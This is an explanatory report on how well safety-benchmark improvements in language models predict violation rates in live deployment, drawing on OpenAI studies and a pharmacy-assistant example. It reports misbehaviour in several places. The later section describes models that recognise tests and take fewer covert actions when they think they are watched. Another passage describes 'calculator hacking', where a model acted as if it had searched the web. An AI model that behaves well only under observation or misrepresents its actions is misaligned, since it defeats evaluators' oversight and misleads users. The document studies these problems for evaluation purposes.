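OpenAI has published the best-documented comparison between a benchmark and live use. In October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users who show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. To measure the effect, OpenAI used language models to grade responses to more than 1,000 challenging conversations in each area, estimated the change in conversations with real users, and had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 responses.

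| Area | Non-compliant on the benchmark | Relative reduction on the benchmark | Estimated reduction in production | Clinicians' reduction, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 72.7% → 7.4% | 90% | 65% | 39% (n = 677) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% (n = 630) |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% → 2.4% | 95% | about 80% | 42% (n = 507) |

The benchmark and production figures compare the new version with the GPT-5 of 15 August. The clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model, so their smaller reductions don't show that the benchmark figures are too high. Their reductions may also be smaller because clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of responses, and random mistakes in both directions make a reduction look smaller.

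All three methods showed an improvement in every area. The benchmark and production figures nearly match for self-harm, but the benchmark overstated the improvement in production for the other two areas. About 10% of the original mental-health non-compliance remained on the benchmark, compared with 35% in production. For emotional reliance, the figures were 5% and 20%.

The choice of test conversations could explain part of this gap. OpenAI built these tests from its existing models' failures, so they cover the old model's known weaknesses and may miss those that only the new model has. OpenAI also used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so the model may have improved most on the kinds of response the guides describe.

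The match for self-harm is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI's estimate of a 65% reduction in production reflects both the new model and additional safeguards. On two other self-harm tests in OpenAI's addendum to the system card, disallowed responses fell from 12.6% to 6.7% (a 47% reduction) and from 19.5% to 11.0% (a 44% reduction). Either test would have understated the improvement in production.

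OpenAI published no baseline rate for production, so readers can't work out how many bad responses the update prevented. It did estimate how common the conversations are:

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% |

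Of a million messages, about 100 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A 65% reduction would leave 7 non-compliant responses to those messages if there had been 20 before, and fewer than 1 if there had been 2. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can significantly change the reported numbers.

One category, extremism, got worse, with disallowed responses rising from 6.7% to 7.5%. The addendum gives no counts, but one more failure in a set of 120 prompts would produce the same change.

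The update is good evidence that a large improvement on hard conversations can come with a large improvement in live use, though it gives little reason to expect the same percentage in both. OpenAI made all the measurements itself, and outsiders can't check the production estimates.

### Test prompts and ordinary traffic

Kaur measured how far public benchmarks are from what people normally type by comparing the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One method compared words and the other used a neural network to compare meaning, and they gave nearly the same result. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19, while the similarity between benchmark prompts and real queries was less than 0.06.

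Kaur acknowledges that the real queries in this comparison came from ordinary use, while deployment also includes people who deliberately try to make the system misbehave. The benchmarks were designed to resemble such attacks and may do so quite well, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

We also can't infer from a difference in wording how much a reduction would shrink, because two questions can look different and cause violations for the same reason. Kaur's logical argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on measuring similarity. Without an assumption linking the test to real use, even a clean test sets no upper limit on the violation rate in deployment, since all the violations could come from a kind of question that's rare in the test but common among users.

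### Benchmark changes and later production rates

A developer can check whether past changes on the benchmark matched later changes in production. OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which covers three successive updates to its GPT-5 Thinking models and nine categories of disallowed content. The benchmark consisted of real prompts that had led models to misbehave.

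It predicted the direction of the production change in 16 of 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right in 7, about as many as expected by chance.

The benchmark's unsafe rate fell in ten of the 27 cases. The percentage changes below follow from the published rates:

| Update and category | Unsafe on the benchmark | Change | Unsafe in production, per 100,000 turns | Change |
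|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2** | | | | |
| Hate | 15.9% → 2.1% | −87% | 38.0 → 17.8 | −53% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% → 7.7% | −53% | 23.6 → 13.2 | −44% |
| Sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | −41% | 53.0 → 88.7 | +67% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% → 0.9% | −90% | 9.4 → 7.2 | −23% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% → 2.1% | −49% | 19.7 → 24.9 | +26% |
| Harassment | 29.4% → 19.0% | −35% | 70.4 → 56.0 | −20% |
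| Self-harm | 7.2% → 4.7% | −35% | 5.5 → 5.0 | −9% |
| Violence | 14.5% → 9.1% | −37% | 11.3 → 11.4 | +1% |
| **GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4** | | | | |
| Self-harm | 4.7% → 1.3% | −72% | 5.0 → 3.7 | −26% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | −100% | 13.2 → 11.4 | −14% |

In all ten cases, the violation rate fell less in production than on the benchmark, or it rose. The median reduction was 51% on the benchmark and 17% in production.

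These ten cases make the benchmark look somewhat worse than it is. Selecting cases where its rate fell favors falls that were partly luck, and eight of the ten come from a single update. Starting instead from the 13 cases where production rates fell avoids that selection, but the benchmark still showed a fall in only seven of them. The updates also replaced whole models, so a refinement aimed at one known weakness might carry over better.

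A benchmark can miss changes altogether. For extremism, none of the four models gave an unsafe response on the benchmark, but in production the rate went from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 turns, then to 0.8 and then to 4.6. Rates this low probably reflect only a handful of responses.

### Replaying real conversations before release

The same study describes an alternative to hand-picked prompts, called deployment simulation:

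1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next response.
4. A language-model judge checks the responses, and the flagged rate becomes the forecast for production.
5. After release, the same judge checks real responses from the new model, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

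Because the sample is random, it contains each kind of question in roughly the proportion users ask it, which addresses the mixture problem. Simulation predicted the direction of change in 20 of the 27 cases, including 12 of the 13 larger changes.

Simulating deployment can also reveal violations that nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 introduced one that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. A benchmark built from earlier failures would not have included this behavior. In a retrospective check, OpenAI found that auditing the simulated responses would have caught it before release.

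Predicting the size of a rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. It forecast that emotional reliance would fall from the previous model's 12.6 turns per 100,000 to 10.6, but the rate rose to 32.1. Across 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change, although they were usually better where the rate changed a lot. OpenAI attributes most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which it may be able to fix.

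The GPT-5.4 test was also less strict than a true forecast. OpenAI finalized the predictions after the model's release but before looking at the production results, then corrected two errors in the comparison figures after seeing those results.

OpenAI now publishes such forecasts with new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that disallowed mental-health responses would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% of turns, and that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%. These forecasts include the baseline rate, which the 2025 announcement lacked. However, the card used a 10% significance threshold without correcting for the number of categories, so one of the two changes could easily be a false positive.

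Comparing forecasts across system cards can be badly misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would break the harassment policy. The next card's forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, was 85% lower, at 0.0086%. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the same method, it found no significant change in harassment. The difference between the forecasts must therefore come largely from changes to the simulation, which OpenAI says were so extensive that it couldn't check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against production.

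If the pharmacy hasn't launched the assistant yet, it has no logs of its own, but it could start from public conversations, as OpenAI did with WildChat, a dataset from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. The WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 64% of the time. WildChat consists of general conversations with ChatGPT, so it would contain few questions like those a pharmacy gets.

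### The software around the model

A benchmark usually sends each prompt straight to the model. A deployed assistant may instead split a question into parts, consult tools or have a second model check the answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested how much this surrounding software, called a scaffold, changes safety scores. The study collected 62,808 responses from six models and analysed 60,112 after exclusions. Its four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and refusing the right requests.

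| Configuration | How it works | Safe responses | Change from direct use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers the prompt | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can call simple tools | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | A critic reviews the answer, and the model may revise it once | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the task, answers the parts separately and combines the answers | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

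The multi-agent configuration, a form of response refinement, produced no overall improvement. It improved results on truthfulness by 4.1 points and on sycophancy by 2.1 points, but losses elsewhere cancelled these gains.

Averages hid much larger differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer who tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

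Much of the map-reduce result probably comes from the test format. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a task into parts. Gringras therefore ran a separate comparison of multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. On the bias benchmark, the rate of unsafe answers was 5.7% in the multiple-choice version and 0.8% in the open-ended one, a reduction of about 86% without any change to the models. The two versions used different scoring methods, which may account for some of the gap.

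The size of this format effect is uncertain. In an earlier post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras put the gap on the bias benchmark at 16.2 points, but the revised paper puts it at 4.8. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was also one of the models tested, though map-reduce still lowered scores by 5.6 points with that model excluded.

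Gringras compared configurations, not versions before and after a refinement, so the study doesn't measure how much of a reduction would remain when the model runs in a scaffold. It does suggest how a reduction could be lost, because some of the scaffolds' internal steps replaced the benchmark's instructions with their own. If the pharmacy's deployed assistant did the same, the model might write part of an answer without receiving the new dosing rule. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that developers report a score for the model and its surrounding software together, and name both.

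### Long conversations and tools

The pharmacy's 40 prompts are single questions, but customers may keep talking, and the percentage reduction is smaller when measured per conversation than per response. If each response in a difficult ten-response conversation had a 25% chance of being flagged, 94% of such conversations would contain at least one flagged response. At 10% per response, 65% still would. Flagged responses would have fallen by 60%, but conversations containing one by only 31%. This calculation assumes that responses are independent, and the gap nearly disappears when violations are rare.

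A reduction measured on a small benchmark may not carry over to deployment, because a model can follow policy less reliably as a conversation goes on. OpenAI tested its 2025 update on long conversations chosen because failure was likely, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. It did not report how many conversations it tested or give an earlier rate for comparison. The GPT-5.5 card describes a harder test, in which a simulated user reacts to each model response and the judge checks every response instead of only the last.

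Deployment simulation only partly captures how a new model would behave in long conversations. The new model continues a real conversation, but the old model wrote all the earlier responses in it. The simulation therefore misses cases where the new model's own earlier responses would have led the user to say something different. OpenAI says that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates in early experiments.

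Tools cause a different problem. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant can look up package leaflets and place orders. The developer has to let it use these tools to see what it would do, but a test shouldn't place real orders. OpenAI has another language model invent realistic tool results instead. It tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. At first, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could also consult the original session, the code and records of past tool results, that rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

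*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar method that Nubank, a digital bank, uses for customer-service agents. Simulated customers talk to an agent that chooses its own tools but receives artificial results. A batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes, and the tests have found faulty tool calls and a server set up without the component that reads tool calls. The simulation doesn't cover what happens inside the tools. Nubank uses it to screen out bad versions, then uses live evaluation to decide what to deploy.

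### When the model recognises the test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will have a lower violation rate in tests than in deployment. This distorts a measured reduction if the model recognises the test more or less often in the second measurement than in the first. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant breaks the policy in 30% of responses to questions it takes to be real, but in only 5% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of the test prompts before refinement and 80% after, its flagged rate falls from 25% to 10%, while the rate for customers whose questions it takes to be real stays at 30%.

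Recent models can usually tell tests from real use. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of those from production. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions. The rates for simulated deployments were much closer to the production rate, which is another advantage of basing simulations on real conversations.

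A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while answering. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of responses to alignment tests (tests for deception and similar behaviour), compared with 0.018% in production. It never did so on tests of ordinary ability such as mathematics, even though it could identify those as tests almost perfectly when asked.

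A model's unprompted remarks about being tested are also an unreliable guide to how often it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results for two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests and version 4.6 recognised 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model raised the subject without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a developer who looked only for such remarks would have concluded that awareness had declined.

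There is also evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. The same paper cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions, meaning actions it hid from its users or developers. In other experiments, the effect varied in size and direction from model to model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

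In 2025, OpenAI trained its o3 model to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, a relative reduction of 97%. OpenAI cautioned that the model might also have become better at recognising tests, which could have affected the result.

Most of this evidence concerns deception and sabotage, where a model has an obvious reason to behave well under observation. It is less clear whether an assistant would answer a dosing question differently if it looked like a test. The pharmacy can easily reduce the risk by using questions in customers' own words, including their spelling mistakes and irrelevant details.

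### Staged release and live sampling

The most direct way to measure the reduction in deployment is to release the new version to some customers first. The pharmacy could randomly assign customers to the old or new instructions, take a random sample of responses from each group, and have people judge whether they violate the policy without knowing which version produced them. The mix of questions would differ between the groups only by chance, and the assistant would run with its real tools and safeguards.

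Random assignment is much better than comparing violation rates from the weeks before and after an update. OpenAI found that these rates often varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from changes OpenAI made during deployment, such as new system prompts. A developer who relied on a before-and-after comparison could mistake such variation for an effect of the refinement.

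In a live comparison, the two groups contain different conversations, so the developer can't pair the results and needs many responses. If violations fell from 1% to 0.4%, the pharmacy would need to judge about 3,000 responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If they fell from 0.01% to 0.004%, it would need about 305,000 from each. At two minutes per response, judging them would take over 10,000 hours for each version.

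Giving the new version to fewer customers protects more of them if it turns out to be worse, but it also slows the measurement. If the assistant answers 1,000 questions a day, collecting 3,000 responses from the new version takes six days when half the customers have it and 60 days when one in 20 does. A smaller group is also less likely to include the few people who would discover a serious failure.

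When violations are rare, the developer can concentrate on reading the responses most likely to contain them. Suppose a simple filter finds that 2,000 of 100,000 live responses mention a dose. Readers check 1,000 of these and find 20 violations, which suggests about 40 among the 2,000. They also check 1,000 of the other 98,000 responses and find none. The upper 95% limit on the violation rate in that group is 0.3%, or about 290 violations. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from responses the filter did not flag, so the quality of the estimate depends on how well the filter catches violations. OpenAI faces the same problem when it searches for sensitive conversations, and accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases.

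OpenAI has developed a more elaborate tool called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find conversations worth examining. A developer who uses such a tool to choose the sample has to know how likely each response was to be chosen and weight the results accordingly. Otherwise the sample would be another collection of hard cases, and its violation rate would be a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

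Even a random sample may leave out part of deployment. OpenAI's production study used only conversations from people who let their data be used to improve models. It excluded business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers using the API, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Violations may be more or less common in those settings. Users also adapt, and someone the assistant refuses under the new instructions may learn within a few weeks how to rephrase the question to get an answer. The pharmacy would therefore have to keep sampling after the full release, with a small group of customers still on the old instructions, to learn whether the reduction lasts.
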